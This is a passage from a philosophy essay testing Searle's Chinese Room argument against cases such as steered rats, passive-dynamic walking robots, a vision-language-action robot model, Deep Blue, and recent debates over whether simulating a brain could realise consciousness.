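Nasuto and colleagues connect this to Searle through a general account of computation, in which a system computes when an outsider constrains its natural activity and gives the results a meaning. On this account, both the animat and the steered rat are formal systems that happen to run on living material. But outside influence can't be enough to turn a brain into a mere symbol manipulator, since teachers and traffic lights influence brains too. The argument needs a reason why these particular influences can't come to mean anything to the animal.

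### The enactive view

They find this reason in enactive cognitive science, which holds that a creature perceives by acting on its surroundings rather than by building descriptions of them in its head. In the version Nasuto and colleagues favour, understanding comes from a living body and brain that maintain themselves while interacting with a changing world. They emphasise autonomy, exploration, social life and autopoiesis (a living thing's continual production of its own parts).

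A bacterium that swims towards sugar is a simple example. It needs the sugar to stay alive, so the sugar matters to it whether or not anyone is there to interpret its movements. The animat has nothing comparable at stake when it avoids a wall, because the neurons in their dish are no worse off if it crashes.

This explains why adding a camera and wheels to a computer might not be enough. It also gives Harnad's argument a different example of what computation can't supply, since an operator can't keep a robot alive by following rules about symbols, just as he can't turn light into signals that way. But the program is again only part of what is required.

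A functionalist will ask whether what matters is being alive or being organised in a certain way. Schweizer, in *Artificial Brains and Hybrid Minds*, says that for functional theories it is "unduly narrow" to sort hybrids by what they are made of, because abstract functional structure matters most. Nasuto and colleagues mention an experiment that seems to support him. Theodore Berger and colleagues gave rats an implant that took over the job of the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, during a spatial task. The rats succeeded only when the device was on. The device isn't alive and doesn't produce its own parts, but it would be strange to say that a rat understood its surroundings less because the device helped it remember them.

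An enactivist can reply that the implant helps because it serves a living rat. That is fair, but it means not every part has to be alive, and we can ask how many do. A robot could also find its own power, protect itself from damage and replace worn parts. If such a robot still lacks understanding, the enactivist needs to say what metabolism adds. If the robot does understand, the enactivist's view is about organisation and is closer to functionalism than it looked.

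In a footnote to the Zombie Mouse paper, Nasuto and colleagues make an exception that creates a further difficulty. They say a steered animal is extremely unlikely to come to understand its imposed movements, unless these happen to match exactly what it would naturally have done, given its needs at the time. Suppose a hungry rat is about to turn left towards some food, just as the experimenter's device makes it turn left. By their exception, this rat might understand what it is doing. But the movement still came from outside, which was supposed to be the whole problem. If the match is enough for understanding, the source of the movement can't be what matters. Otherwise, they should drop the exception and explain what the rat lacks when it is hungry, sees the food and goes where it wanted to go.

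## How much of a robot's movement and perception its program explains

When the experimenter steered the rat to the left, the pulse in its brain, its training and its legs were among the causes of its turn. A robot's program is also only one of several causes of its movements, and some machines walk with no program at all. This matters for the second claim of strong AI, that the program explains the human capacity, because a program can't explain much about a movement that the body would have made without it.

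### Walking without a program

Toys that waddle down a ramp date back to at least 1888. In the late 1980s Tad McGeer, an aeronautical engineer, worked out why they don't fall over or stop. *Passive Dynamic Walking* (McGeer 1990) begins with a wagon wheel that has spokes but no rim. As it rolls, the wheel loses a fixed fraction of its speed each time a spoke hits the ground, so it soon stops on a level floor. On a slope, gravity adds energy between impacts. Above a certain speed, the impacts take away more energy than gravity adds, and below it they take away less. The wheel therefore settles at that speed, although no part of it measures speed.

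McGeer then replaces the spokes with two stiff legs that have curved feet and a hinge at the hip. One leg carries the weight and rolls forward over its foot while the other swings freely, like a pendulum. In the simplest version of his model, the swing takes about two-thirds of the pendulum's full period, however long the step is, so the free foot comes forward at the right moment to take the weight. Each step ends in the conditions needed to start the next.

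His test machine walked down a slope of 2.5 per cent at 0.46 metres a second. He calculated that any error in its speed would shrink to about 70 per cent with each step, so only about a sixth would be left after five steps. The machine couldn't fall sideways because it had outer legs on both sides of a central one. *A Three-Dimensional Passive-Dynamic Walking Robot with Two Legs and Knees* (Collins, Wisse and Ruina, 2001) described the first such walker to have knees and only two legs. It used 1.3 watts, all from gravity.

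The swinging leg follows no program that Searle's operator could carry out by hand. If the leg "computes" when to land, then a falling apple also computes, in the same sense, when to hit the ground.

### Adding a little power

A passive walker can't cross a level floor, since nothing replaces the energy it loses at each impact. Collins, Ruina and colleagues (2005) built three robots that replace this energy with small motors or air-powered muscles. In the Cornell robot, a foot about to hit the ground closes a switch, and a spring in the other ankle then pushes off. A motor slowly rewinds the spring. The hip has no motor, and the knees have only latches.

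*Supporting Online Material for Efficient bipedal robots based on passive-dynamic walkers* (Collins, Ruina and colleagues, 2005) reports that the Cornell robot's program has only 68 lines and receives about 20 bits of information per step. The program of a robot built at Delft has about 30 lines, and its only input is the moment when a foot touches the ground. Neither program specifies the path of a leg.

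Engineers compare walkers of different sizes by dividing the energy each one uses by its weight multiplied by the distance it travels. They can count either all the energy or only the mechanical work that the motors or muscles do.

| | All energy | Mechanical work |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Cornell robot | 0.2 | 0.055 |
| Delft robot | 5.3 | 0.08 |
| MIT robot | 10.5 | 0.02 (estimate) |
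| Honda's Asimo | 3.2 (estimate) | 1.6 (estimate) |

Asimo, a humanoid robot that continuously controlled every joint angle, did roughly thirty times as much mechanical work per unit of weight and distance as the Cornell robot. But Asimo could turn, climb stairs and avoid obstacles, whereas the Cornell robot could only walk forward. Even when best tuned, the Cornell robot walked successfully on only about 30 per cent of attempts.

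The first column also shows that a good body doesn't guarantee low energy use. The Delft robot lost most of its energy by releasing compressed gas. The MIT robot scored worse than Asimo largely because it was light and slow and carried a powerful computer.

That computer ran a learning program with 35 adjustable numbers. The robot could already walk down a ramp with all its motor commands at zero, so the program only had to learn to keep it walking on level ground. It made small random changes to the numbers at each step and tracked which changes helped. It usually found a good set after about ten minutes, or 600 steps, and kept adjusting the numbers as the robot crossed bricks, tiles and carpet. The program explains how this robot recovers from a push on a level floor, but it could learn so quickly because the robot's body already did most of what walking requires.

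### From camera images to movements

Nobody has found a body that can fold shirts through gravity and its own mechanics alone. For tasks like this, many engineers now use vision-language-action models. Such a model takes in camera images, an instruction in words and the positions of the robot's joints, and outputs a short series of movements (*How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments*, 2026). Engineers train a network on recordings of robots and people performing tasks, rather than writing its rules line by line. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output.

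Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe a model of this kind from the company Physical Intelligence. It has about five billion parameters and works in a loop:

1. Up to four cameras supply current images and some from the last few seconds. The joints supply their positions.
2. A prompt gives the task, such as peeling vegetables, and the next part of it, such as picking up the peeler. It also asks for high speed, high quality and no mistakes. A separate model can add pictures of how the scene should look shortly.
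3. A network of about four billion parameters, which started out as a general model of images and text, processes all this.
4. A smaller network of 860 million parameters starts with random numbers and refines them in five rounds into 50 successive commands for the arms.
5. Most of the robots follow 50 commands a second. They use only the first 15 or 25 of each set, which takes 0.3 or 0.5 seconds, and then switch to a new set based on newer images.
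6. A simple controller turns each command into force at the joints, pushing harder the further a joint is from where it should be.

In one evaluation, the robots followed series of three to six instructions in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in the training data. They tidied things away, opened furniture and wiped up spills. Across the paper's evaluations, success rates were often above 90 per cent for tasks the model had trained on, and between 60 and 80 per cent for new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. The robot couldn't do an unfamiliar job that took several minutes, such as cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer, from a single request, though it could load the air fryer if a person talked it through each step.

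These are the developer's own results, and Ai and colleagues admit that they can't always tell whether a task is new, because the training data are so varied. Other researchers have found weaker results when testing other models. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) reports results for π0.5, an earlier model in the same series. On two tasks from its training, it always succeeded at taking meat off a grill and never succeeded at placing cups. Its success rate on unfamiliar tasks averaged about 24 per cent, and its failures included closing a laptop and putting an umbrella in a stand. In *VLA-REPLICA* (2026), a benchmark with real robots, a controller called ACT succeeded on 18 per cent of familiar set-ups and 8 per cent of unfamiliar ones. These figures don't refute the results for π0.7, but they suggest that one model's success in an unfamiliar kitchen is weak evidence about learned controllers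 in general.

### Changing one thing at a time

Without its programmed push-off, the Cornell robot would stop on a level floor, and only one of the foot shapes its builders tried led to successful walking. Because the push-off and the foot shape are both necessary, their contributions don't add up to a total, so it makes no sense to ask what percentage of the walking comes from the program. A more useful experiment changes the program, the body or the surroundings, keeps the other two the same, and measures how much the movement changes.

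Two tests of π0.7 come close to this for the program. In its training data, robots clearing a table put rubbish in the rubbish bin and dishes in a separate bin. The experimenters asked for the opposite, and the robot put the dishes in the rubbish bin. The arms and the table can't account for this change, so the explanation must include what the program did with the instruction. Earlier models with the same sort of body often repeated the pattern in the training data instead of following the instruction.

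*Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) reports tests in which a robot had to complete a long sequence with unfamiliar objects, including a toy chicken and a pepper. A model with extra training on robot data scored 82.5 per cent. A model without that training scored 47.5 per cent, and often missed objects or failed to recover from a bad grasp. Since the models differed in their training, we should look to the training to explain the gap. The body could still have contributed to both scores, because both models used the same one.

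To test the body's contribution, one can run the same program on different arms. Ai and colleagues had collected most of their examples of folding on small, light arms and none on a pair of much larger, heavier industrial ones. On the heavy arms, the model folded a shirt in 80 per cent of trials. It also approached the cloth from straight above, which suited those arms better, whereas people controlling the light arms had often tilted the gripper. So the grasp depended on the body, but the program adapted to the difference. (The test covers a fairly narrow range of bodies, since both robots had two arms and simple two-fingered grippers, and the model had practised other tasks on the heavy pair.)

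Passive walkers are well suited to experiments that change only the surroundings. With its commands set to zero, the MIT robot walked down a ramp but stopped on a level floor, although its body and idle program were the same in both cases. A similar experiment with π0.7 would ideally vary the lighting, the height of the table and the friction of the cloth separately, because a new kitchen changes all of them at once.

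The program explains more of a robot's perception than of its walking. Someone asked the robot to pick up the object he would use to eat soup. The robot needs its cameras for this, but they would send the same picture of a spoon to any model. π0.7 therefore did better than its predecessors on requests like this because of how it processed the images. The body still partly affects what the program receives. The robot has a camera on each wrist, and moving an arm may reveal a handle hidden behind a bowl.

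### Computation against dynamics

People who think that computation is the wrong way to explain skilled movement often cite passive walkers. They argue that a body, a nervous system and a floor form a single system in which each part continuously affects the others. They would explain the movement with equations for how the whole system changes over time, as McGeer did for his walkers, rather than with a program that receives a description of the world and outputs commands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that views of the mind as embodied, or embedded in its surroundings, have gained many supporters since the 1990s.

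The best evidence for this view is how much control engineers can leave out of a walking machine. McGeer arranges such machines on a scale from full control to none. At one end is a biped from 1984 that moved entirely by feedback, with a controller that commanded each joint's next position and corrected the errors. Another machine from the same year applied forces calculated in advance and made small corrections only between steps. McGeer's own machine, at the other end, had no control at all. If its legs move in much the same way as those of the fully controlled biped, then walking doesn't fundamentally require that biped's elaborate calculations.

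But steady walking is a favourable case, because each step is like the last and everything that matters is already acting on the feet. The computational approach does better when a movement depends on something that isn't physically acting on the body at the time, such as an instruction to put the dishes in the wrong bin, or a memory. π0.7 could also do tasks that required it to keep track of things it had seen earlier, and nothing about the present scene or the shape of the arms would explain its success. It must carry some record of the past, and a natural explanation of its behaviour will mention what the record is about.

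A dynamicist can accept that there is such a record and deny that it consists of symbols. That seems fair, since a learned network has no list in which one could look up "spoon". But for the Chinese Room argument, the network is as much a program as Schank's scripts were. One pass through it consists of multiplications, additions and other simple operations on numbers, and a person could do these on paper without knowing what the numbers were for.

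The two approaches are also easier to combine than their supporters sometimes suggest. Collins and colleagues argue that human joint movements may be determined "as much by morphology as by motor control" (morphology is the body's shape and build). But in the same article they treat the MIT robot's learning as a problem in optimal feedback control, which means finding the rule that turns sensor readings into commands at the lowest average cost, despite noise. They cite emerging evidence that the same mathematics describes how animals learn to move.

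That evidence would only partly support a computational explanation. A mathematician can describe a soap film settling into the shape with the smallest area as solving an optimisation problem, but no one thinks the film runs a program. To show that an animal computes its movements, researchers would also have to find something inside it that carries information about the costs or errors, and show that altering it changes the movement.

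### Does the robot's program explain what people do?

If a program fully explained how a robot walks, that would show that walking can work that way, but people might still walk differently.

Collins and colleagues suggest that, since their robots walk with very simple control, steady human walking might need only simple control too. The similarities between the robots and people in energy use and leg motion give this some support. But McGeer found an important difference when he measured himself. When he stood on a ledge and let one leg dangle, it took about 1.4 seconds to swing there and back. When he walked, each step took 0.50 to 0.55 seconds, less than 40 per cent of that period, compared with about 65 per cent for his simple model. His leg was moving too fast to be swinging freely, so his muscles must have been doing something that has no counterpart in the passive machine.

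Ai and colleagues compared the learned model with people by asking ten highly experienced operators to fold the shirt by remote control with the heavy arms, which none of them had used for folding before. The operators succeeded 80.6 per cent of the time, almost the same as the model's 80 per cent. This result is impressive as engineering but close to worthless as evidence about human motor control, partly because the people weren't folding with their own hands, and partly because two very different processes can have the same success rate.

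A model's failures would be more informative than its successes. The patient D.F.'s grip, for example, became inaccurate after a two-second delay. Suppose a model of grasping also became inaccurate after a delay when someone disabled a particular part of it, and the intact model's errors matched those of healthy people. We would then have some reason to think that the model worked as people do, which its ability to fold a shirt doesn't give us.

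A program can specify the cause of a robot's movement without helping anyone understand it. Someone who reads the Cornell robot's 68 lines of code can see why its ankle pushed off. But someone with a complete list of π0.7's five billion parameters could in principle calculate every command it would give and still not know why it went for the sleeve rather than the collar. Researchers would still have to find which patterns in the network keep track of the sleeve, much as neuroscientists do with a brain.

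### Centuries for half a second

Searle's operator inside the robot has to do this calculation himself. Each parameter typically takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so one pass through a network with N parameters takes about 2N operations. If the operator does one operation per second without stopping, a pass through a network with three billion parameters takes him six billion seconds, or about 190 years. A pass through π0.7, which has five billion parameters, takes him about 317 years.

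Even this estimate is a minimum, since it counts each parameter only once. The smaller network applies its 860 million parameters to each of the 50 commands in each of the five rounds, which alone takes 430 billion operations and about 13,600 years.

The robot's own computer takes 38 to 127 milliseconds, depending on how many images it processes. The robot needs a new set of commands after at most half a second of movement, so on the lower estimate the operator is about twenty billion times too slow. Even if the whole population of the world shared the work perfectly, it would need more than a second, and, as with Block's nation, nobody could report on the whole run.

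The Cornell robot, by contrast, takes about one step a second, and its program only has to notice a switch or two and release a spring. A person with quick reactions, watching lights and pressing buttons, might almost keep up. He could make the robot walk without knowing it, as Searle imagined, and would not need impossible speed, but only because the legs themselves produce nearly all of the movement. In these two robots, at least, a person could keep up only with the program that explains little of the movement, because the program that explains a lot is far too fast for anyone to carry out.

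### Does it matter how fast he works?

Dennett thinks speed matters for intelligence, while Maudlin thinks it doesn't matter for thinking or consciousness. In "Fast Thinking" (1987), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Dennett calls speed "of the essence" for intelligence. How much speed a creature needs depends on its surroundings. A mind too slow to escape predators in this world might do very well in one where everything happened slowly.

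The encyclopedia adds, in support of Maudlin, that Searle's argument was about understanding, not speed of thought. If we met aliens who thought a thousand times faster than we do, we wouldn't conclude that we had never understood our own languages.

Dennett and Maudlin can both be right, because they are talking about different capacities. An answer to the question about the burnt hamburger is still correct even if it arrives three centuries late. But timing is part of what catching a ball is, so a hand that closes after the ball has passed hasn't caught it at all.

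Programs of the kind Searle has in mind specify the order of their steps but not how long each one takes. So the same program, in the same robot body, can catch a ball when a fast computer runs it and miss when a person does. Even with a camera and a hand attached, the right program must also run fast enough to catch the ball. To allow for this, the engineers trained π0.7 to cope with delays of up to 240 milliseconds.

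Some movements depend less on timing than catching does. McGeer distinguishes walking machines that are balanced at every moment, which need at least four legs, from those that are always partly falling. An operator could take a century to work out each step of a balanced machine, as long as the motors held its legs still while he worked. A biped that is always partly falling would fall over before he finished his first multiplication. Folding a shirt is mostly like moving the balanced machine, because the shirt stays where it is between movements.

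When the operator executes the program by hand, the effect of his slowness depends on the claim. He can't test the claim that a program is enough for catching when it runs at full speed in a suitable body, because he can't run it at full speed. But if the claim is that a program is enough for *seeing* the ball, he can keep the images on paper for as long as he likes, and a defender who wants to dismiss him has to explain why an experience couldn't take centuries. On Maudlin's view, the operator's slowness is no reason to ignore his report that he saw nothing, or to deny that something else is seeing the ball very slowly.

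## When simulating a capacity amounts to having it

An operator who is too slow to make a robot catch a ball could still work out on paper how the robot would catch it. He would write the positions of the hand and the ball in two columns, and at some point the numbers would match, but nobody would say that he had caught anything.

Searle made the same point in 1980 with fires and rainstorms. A computer simulation of a large fire doesn't burn down the neighbourhood, and a simulated rainstorm doesn't leave anyone drenched. He saw no more reason to expect a simulation of understanding to understand, or a simulation of pain to hurt. He said that people who expect this confuse simulation with duplication. A duplicate has the power to produce what a process produces, whereas a simulation only models the steps, so a program that modelled lactation in every detail would produce no milk.

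In other cases, simulating a capacity seems to amount to having it. If a phone simulates an old desk calculator and someone enters 7 + 5, the phone shows 12, which is the actual sum and can be used to pay a bill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives similar examples involving hearts and legs. An artificial heart might be a simulation of a heart or a heart made of different materials. People with artificial legs seem to walk, and so do some robots.

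Artificial hearts and legs are weaker examples than the calculator because they show only that a capacity can be reproduced in a different material, which Searle never denied. An artificial heart moves blood because it is a pump, and a computer simulation of the same heart would move no blood. The calculator is the only one of these examples in which a computer simulation seems to have the capacity it simulates.

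### Digesting a pizza

Searle returned to the distinction in April 1999, when he reviewed a book by Ray Kurzweil in The New York Review of Books. Kurzweil had predicted that people would one day have their brains scanned and go on living as software. Searle answered that a computer simulating the brain processes behind consciousness would not thereby be conscious, just as a computer running a perfect simulation of a stomach could not digest a pizza.

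Kurzweil replied the next month in a letter to The New York Review of Books. A properly designed artificial stomach *could* digest the pizza, he said, and he had in mind a "functionally equivalent re-creation" of the brain's causal powers. He pointed out that doctors already replace the function of parts of the brain in people with deafness or Parkinson's disease.

Searle thought the phrase "functionally equivalent" hid the problem. His pocket calculator is equivalent to him, or better, at producing answers to arithmetic problems, but not at producing the conscious thoughts he has while solving them. We can't judge whether a machine is equivalent to a brain until we specify what it is supposed to be equivalent *at*.

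This is a good reply, and it also explains why the stomach is an easy case. A stomach has to break down food, and we can check whether an artificial one does. It would be much harder to check whether an artificial brain was conscious, since it would say that it was in either case. (Searle remarks that he can already program his computer to print "I am conscious".)

The two men agreed on more than the tone of their exchange suggests. Searle wrote that he had no objection in principle to an artificial brain that caused consciousness through a different chemistry, but he objected to the idea that the program could cause it.

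### Who is playing chess?

Chess is a harder case for Searle than digestion, because chess moves are not a physical product like milk. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that the person working through Turing's paper machine need not know he is involved in a game, since a string such as "N–QB7" could mean nothing to him. During the war, Turing wrote English-language programs for human "computers", who did calculations to help decipher German messages without needing to know what the programs did.

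Searle described nearly the same set-up in his review of Kurzweil and called it the Chess Room Argument. A man who doesn't know how to play chess receives symbols that, unknown to him, represent positions on a board. He looks them up in a book and hands back more symbols. If the book is good enough, he wins, and people outside conclude that he understands chess. Searle says they are mistaken, and that if the man doesn't understand chess from running the program, no other computer does "solely on that basis".

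His target was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that had beaten the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. According to The New York Review of Books, Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second and followed possible moves about twelve levels deep. It then scored each final position, taking into account what IBM said were some 8,000 factors, and worked backwards from the scores to choose a move.

For example, suppose White has two moves and Black has two replies to each. The replies to the first move lead to positions that score 9 and 2 for White, and the replies to the second lead to positions that score 5 and 4. The program scores each move as if Black will choose the reply that is worse for White. The first move therefore scores 2 and the second scores 4, so the program plays the second.

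A person could do all this by hand, though at one position a minute it would take about 380 years to do what Deep Blue did in one second. The slowness matters less here than it did for catching a ball, because chess can be played without a time limit.

Searle held that Kasparov was literally playing chess. In his view, Kasparov was looking at the board, working out his next move and planning a strategy, and nothing like this happened inside Deep Blue. Searle is now claiming that the computer doesn't play chess, which goes further than the room argument's conclusion that the man doesn't understand it.

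If Deep Blue wasn't playing, it is hard to say who was. The operator in the chess room is a poor candidate, because he doesn't know that the game exists. He is like a postman who delivers a letter with a chess move in it. If he memorised the program, he could produce winning moves in his head, but he still couldn't recognise a chessboard or say which side was ahead.

Searle thought the real contest was between Kasparov and a team of engineers and programmers. The team deserves credit for Deep Blue's win, but its members didn't choose the moves. Kasparov had teachers too, and nobody says that they played his games. People can do things by means of machines, as a builder does when he lifts a load with a crane, but the builder decides what to lift and where to put it down.

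It would also be odd to say that nobody played against Kasparov. The game had legal moves and a loser, and the replies to his moves depended on what those moves were. The best candidate for his opponent is the whole system. The operator isn't playing but the system is, so the transfer step can again fail. Searle can insist that playing requires conscious thought, and in that sense only Kasparov was playing. But then the claim that the system doesn't play depends on the claim that it isn't conscious, which the chess room gives no new reason to believe.

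A system that only handles symbols can play chess because the material doesn't matter to the game. People can use bottle tops as pieces, or exchange moves by post. Searle objected that Deep Blue's symbols could equally well have represented baseball plays or dance steps, and a simpler game suggests that he had a point. Two players take turns to pick different numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to have three numbers that add up to 15 wins. The numbers can go in a square:

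| 2 | 7 | 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |

Every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, and no other set of three numbers does. Picking numbers therefore has exactly the same structure as noughts and crosses, so a program for one game is also a program for the other. Even with games, then, the program determines how well the machine plays but not which game it is playing. That depends on what the machine's symbols are connected to, such as a grid on a screen, and on what its opponent is doing.

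### Does an adding machine add?

In 1985, the philosopher Fred Dretske denied that adding machines literally add. He said that we do the adding and use the machines to do it. Searle had conceded slightly more in 1980, writing that his desk adding machine had calculating capacities but no intentionality.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Dretske thought that natural selection and learning play a crucial part in giving a state genuine content. On this view, if lightning struck a swamp and by chance produced a molecule-for-molecule copy of you, the copy would behave as you do but have no beliefs. The encyclopedia compares states like the copy's to counterfeit money, which may look perfect but has the wrong origin. It adds that Dretske's account would apparently allow an artificial system to have real beliefs if it acquired the right history by learning.

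This view is more plausible for beliefs than for adding. A shop's till gives the right total to a cashier who never learned arithmetic. If the till doesn't add and the cashier can't, it isn't clear who or what added up the bill. It seems simpler to say that the till adds, in the sense that it reliably produces sums, but has no thoughts about numbers. History also seems less relevant to experience than to belief. The swamp copy's belief that it went to school may depend on a past it never had, but if it had copies of your teeth and nerves, it is hard to see why its toothache would depend on such a past.

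The till raises the more general question of whether knowing how to do something is more than doing it reliably. Either can occur without the other. A pianist with two broken wrists still knows how to play the piano. A beginner can play two grandmasters at once, White against one and Black against the other, and copy each grandmaster's moves onto the other board. He will win one game and lose the other, or draw both, without knowing anything about strategy.

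People who think know-how is just a kind of ability can say that the beginner lacks it because he succeeds only with two grandmasters in the room. The chess room would find good moves against anyone, so by this standard the system knows how to play. Others will say that knowing how to play requires understanding *why* a move is good, and that looking up scores in a table doesn't involve such understanding.

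The second view can't require too much, however. Copeland mentions that modules in our brains solve the equations that let us catch cricket balls. A fielder knows how to catch without having any idea of those equations. But he does know that he is catching a ball, whereas the operator in the chess room doesn't know that he is producing chess moves. The operator therefore lacks something ordinary players have, but it doesn't follow that the system lacks know-how. That depends on whether know-how has to be conscious, which we can't determine from the chess example.

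### Chalmers's rule

In 1996, Chalmers proposed that a simulation of X is itself an X when being an X is an *organizational invariant*. Such a property depends only on a system's functional organization, the pattern of causes among its parts.

Being a storm is not an organizational invariant. A computer's parts could affect one another just as the regions of air in a storm do, but a storm also needs moving air. Digestion likewise needs food, and lactation needs milk. Playing chess is an organizational invariant, or close to one, if we set aside the question of which game the symbols belong to.

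Walking is an intermediate case. Robots can walk because the legs can be steel instead of bone, but there must be legs, and they must carry something over the ground. A computer simulation of McGeer's walking machine could correctly predict the machine's speed without moving. A simulation of a walking robot has at most the robot's organisation, but not its legs.

To use the rule, we need to know what it takes to be an X. Everyone knows roughly what it takes to be a storm or a game of chess, but what it takes to be a pain is in dispute. Functionalists can accept the rule and count pain as an organizational invariant almost by definition, because they think pain is a causal role. Searle can also accept the rule but deny that pain is an organizational invariant, because he thinks it depends on particular causal powers of the brain. Chalmers supports his own answer with separate arguments about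 fading and dancing qualia, and without some such argument we can't use the rule to decide the case of pain.

The rule explains why lists of examples settle so little. Searle's examples all require a certain material or a physical effect, such as burning or getting wet. His opponents prefer examples that require neither, such as sums and games. Each list makes it seem natural to group pain with the examples on it.

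Playing chess also puts fewer constraints on how a program works inside than having pain would, since a program can choose its moves in a completely different way from Kasparov and still play. Even if pain is an organizational invariant, a program that only gives the answers a person in pain would give may lack the organization that pain requires.

### Maps and model aeroplanes

New arguments about the storm comparison appeared in 2026. Alexander Lerchner used the term "abstraction fallacy" for the mistake of treating an abstract computational description as if it were a physical process in the system it describes. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, agree with him and trace the idea through earlier writers, starting with Alfred Korzybski's 1933 saying that the map is not the territory. A weather model that correctly forecasts a storm is not a storm, and they think a computational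 model of thinking is likewise only a map of what goes on in a brain.

Lerchner also describes a "transduction fallacy" about robots. A robot's program deals only with the numbers it gets from the sensors, through a converter that an engineer has calibrated. Lerchner therefore says it is a mistake to think that processing these numbers could produce a subject of experience, however good the sensors are.

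This is close to Searle's answer to the robot reply. His answer has to rest on his later claim that computation is relative to an observer, and that the robot's numbers, unlike nerve signals, therefore exist only in an engineer's description. It can't rest on the program's lack of direct contact with the world, because the inner parts of a brain don't receive light either, only signals from nerves.

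Lerchner says that a non-biological system could be conscious if engineers gave it the right physical dynamics. Bishop and Nasuto think these dynamics must be self-organising and grounded in metabolism, but they also leave open the possibility of artificial consciousness.

The saying about maps is true, but it doesn't show that a simulated brain lacks consciousness. A model aeroplane represents a real one, and some model aeroplanes also fly. Likewise, the computer that runs a brain simulation is a physical object whose parts affect one another, and using it as a model doesn't remove any of its properties. We still have to ask whether its own physical processes are the kind that consciousness needs.

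Bishop and Nasuto expect this kind of objection from philosophers who think that computation is a real property of organised mechanisms. They answer that someone still has to choose which physical states to group together and where the system ends, and that the physical facts don't settle these choices. This would be a serious problem if every grouping were as good as any other, but biologists have to choose boundaries too. Anatomists have to decide where the stomach ends and the intestine begins, and a pizza is digested the same way wherever they draw the line.

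### What a realisation has to copy

Kanai and Ma defend the opposite view. They say a computer *simulates* a brain when an observer interprets the computer's states as standing for the brain's states. It *realises* the brain's organisation when it has that organisation in its own right. The same computer can do both, so we can't conclude that something isn't conscious just because it is a simulation.

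Their main result is that if an experience depends only on a system's intrinsic causal organisation, any system with the same organisation has the same experience. They admit that this follows almost immediately from their definitions. They also give a version for imperfect copies, which says that if the organisation of two systems differs by less than ε, their experiences differ by less than Lε, where L is a fixed number. This version assumes that small changes in organisation never produce disproportionately large changes in experience. It also requires a way to measure both kinds of difference, which they do not specify.

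They say more about what counts as the same organisation. They describe a machine with two memory cells, x and y, each holding a 0 or a 1. At every step, x takes the old value of y, and y becomes 1 if exactly one of the old x and the current input is 1. The machine's output is x. If both cells start at 0 and the inputs are 1, 0 and 1, the machine runs like this:

| | Start | After input 1 | After input 0 | After input 1 |
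|---|---|---|---|---|
| x (output) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| y | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If someone changed y to 0 after the first step, the output after the second step would be 0 instead of 1. A lookup table that stored the right output for every series of inputs would give the same outputs as the machine, but it would have no cell y to change. Kanai and Ma conclude that the table lacks the machine's internal organisation. They say the same of an "unfolded" circuit, which has a new pair of cells for every step, because no single part plays the role of y throughout.

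This is a stricter test than giving the right answers, and it excludes some systems that Searle would also want to exclude. But it is unclear why having a toothache should depend on whether one cell stores a series of values or several cells store one value each. Kanai and Ma deliberately leave the question of whether the lasting cell is important to theories of consciousness.

They also respond to the storm comparison. Simulated water doesn't make the computer wet, but inside the simulation it might make a virtual body float or dissolve virtual salt, so they think we should ask which set of causal relations we mean. Virtual water still won't quench anyone's actual thirst, however, and this doesn't answer Searle, who wants to know whether a virtual toothache actually hurts.

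Kanai and Ma also suggest that people who use the comparison mistake a failure to duplicate the brain for a failure to realise its organisation. By "duplicate" they mean make a copy with the same physical make-up. For Searle, duplication required only the same causal powers, and he accepted that a different chemistry might provide them.

### Must a conscious system be alive?

In 2025 the neuroscientist Anil Seth defended a biological view of consciousness. As Kanai and Ma describe his view, consciousness may require the causal powers of neurons, other cells or metabolism, or an organism's continual maintenance of itself. If any of this is right, a simulation of a brain's signals lacks something essential to consciousness, just as a simulated storm lacks water.

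Kanai and Ma reply that if such features matter, they are part of the organisation a machine would have to realise, and a digital simulation without them will fail. But they think Seth should say what the biological features *do* for consciousness. If another material could do the same thing, living tissue isn't essential.

Asking Seth for an explanation is reasonable, but the reply partly assumes functionalism. It takes for granted that metabolism could matter only by playing some role, whereas someone might think that consciousness requires metabolism itself, as rain requires water. The theory also risks becoming empty, because Kanai and Ma are willing to count chemistry, energy flow and even quantum effects as part of the organisation if consciousness turns out to depend on them. Their principle then amounts to little more than the claim that systems alike in every way that matters to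 consciousness are alike in consciousness.

Searle made a similar complaint in 1980. People at Berkeley had told him that engineers would eventually build devices with whatever causal processes understanding requires, and that these devices would be artificial intelligence too. His only objection was that this trivialised strong AI, which had begun as the specific claim that mental processes are computations.

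Integrated information theory holds that consciousness depends on the cause-effect structure of the physical system itself, and a computer might lack the required structure. Findlay and colleagues used the theory in 2024 to argue that an ordinary computer could simulate another system's functions perfectly without having the same experience. Kanai and Ma answer that the theory shouldn't assume that pieces of hardware are the right units to analyze. They also think that a system might be conscious at more than one level of description, which the theory rules out. This disagreement is about the theory, and the comparison with simulated storms doesn't support either side.

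### At what level does consciousness arise?

Seth also co-developed a framework that helps explain what the storm comparison assumes. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) arranges theories of consciousness by the level of description at which, according to each theory, a system's experience is fixed. The five levels are the system's behaviour, its computations, its physical causal structure, its organisation as a living thing, and its relations with its environment. For example, a theory belongs to the computational level if it implies that two systems with the same computations must have the same experiences.

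We know that a computational description of a storm leaves out the air and water, but we don't know which level matters for consciousness. If it is the computational level, a simulation that performs the right computations has everything consciousness requires. If it is the level of the living organism, a simulated brain could lack as much as a simulated storm does. Someone who argues that a simulated brain can't be conscious because a simulated storm isn't wet has therefore assumed that the computational level isn't the one that matters, while someone who argues that it must be conscious because a simulated chess player really plays chess has assumed that it is.

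The choice of level can make a large difference. When Chandaria and colleagues tried a statistical model on current language models, the probability of consciousness ranged from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending on how they weighted each level and read the evidence. They warn that this range shows the statistical model's sensitivity to assumptions and is not an established estimate.

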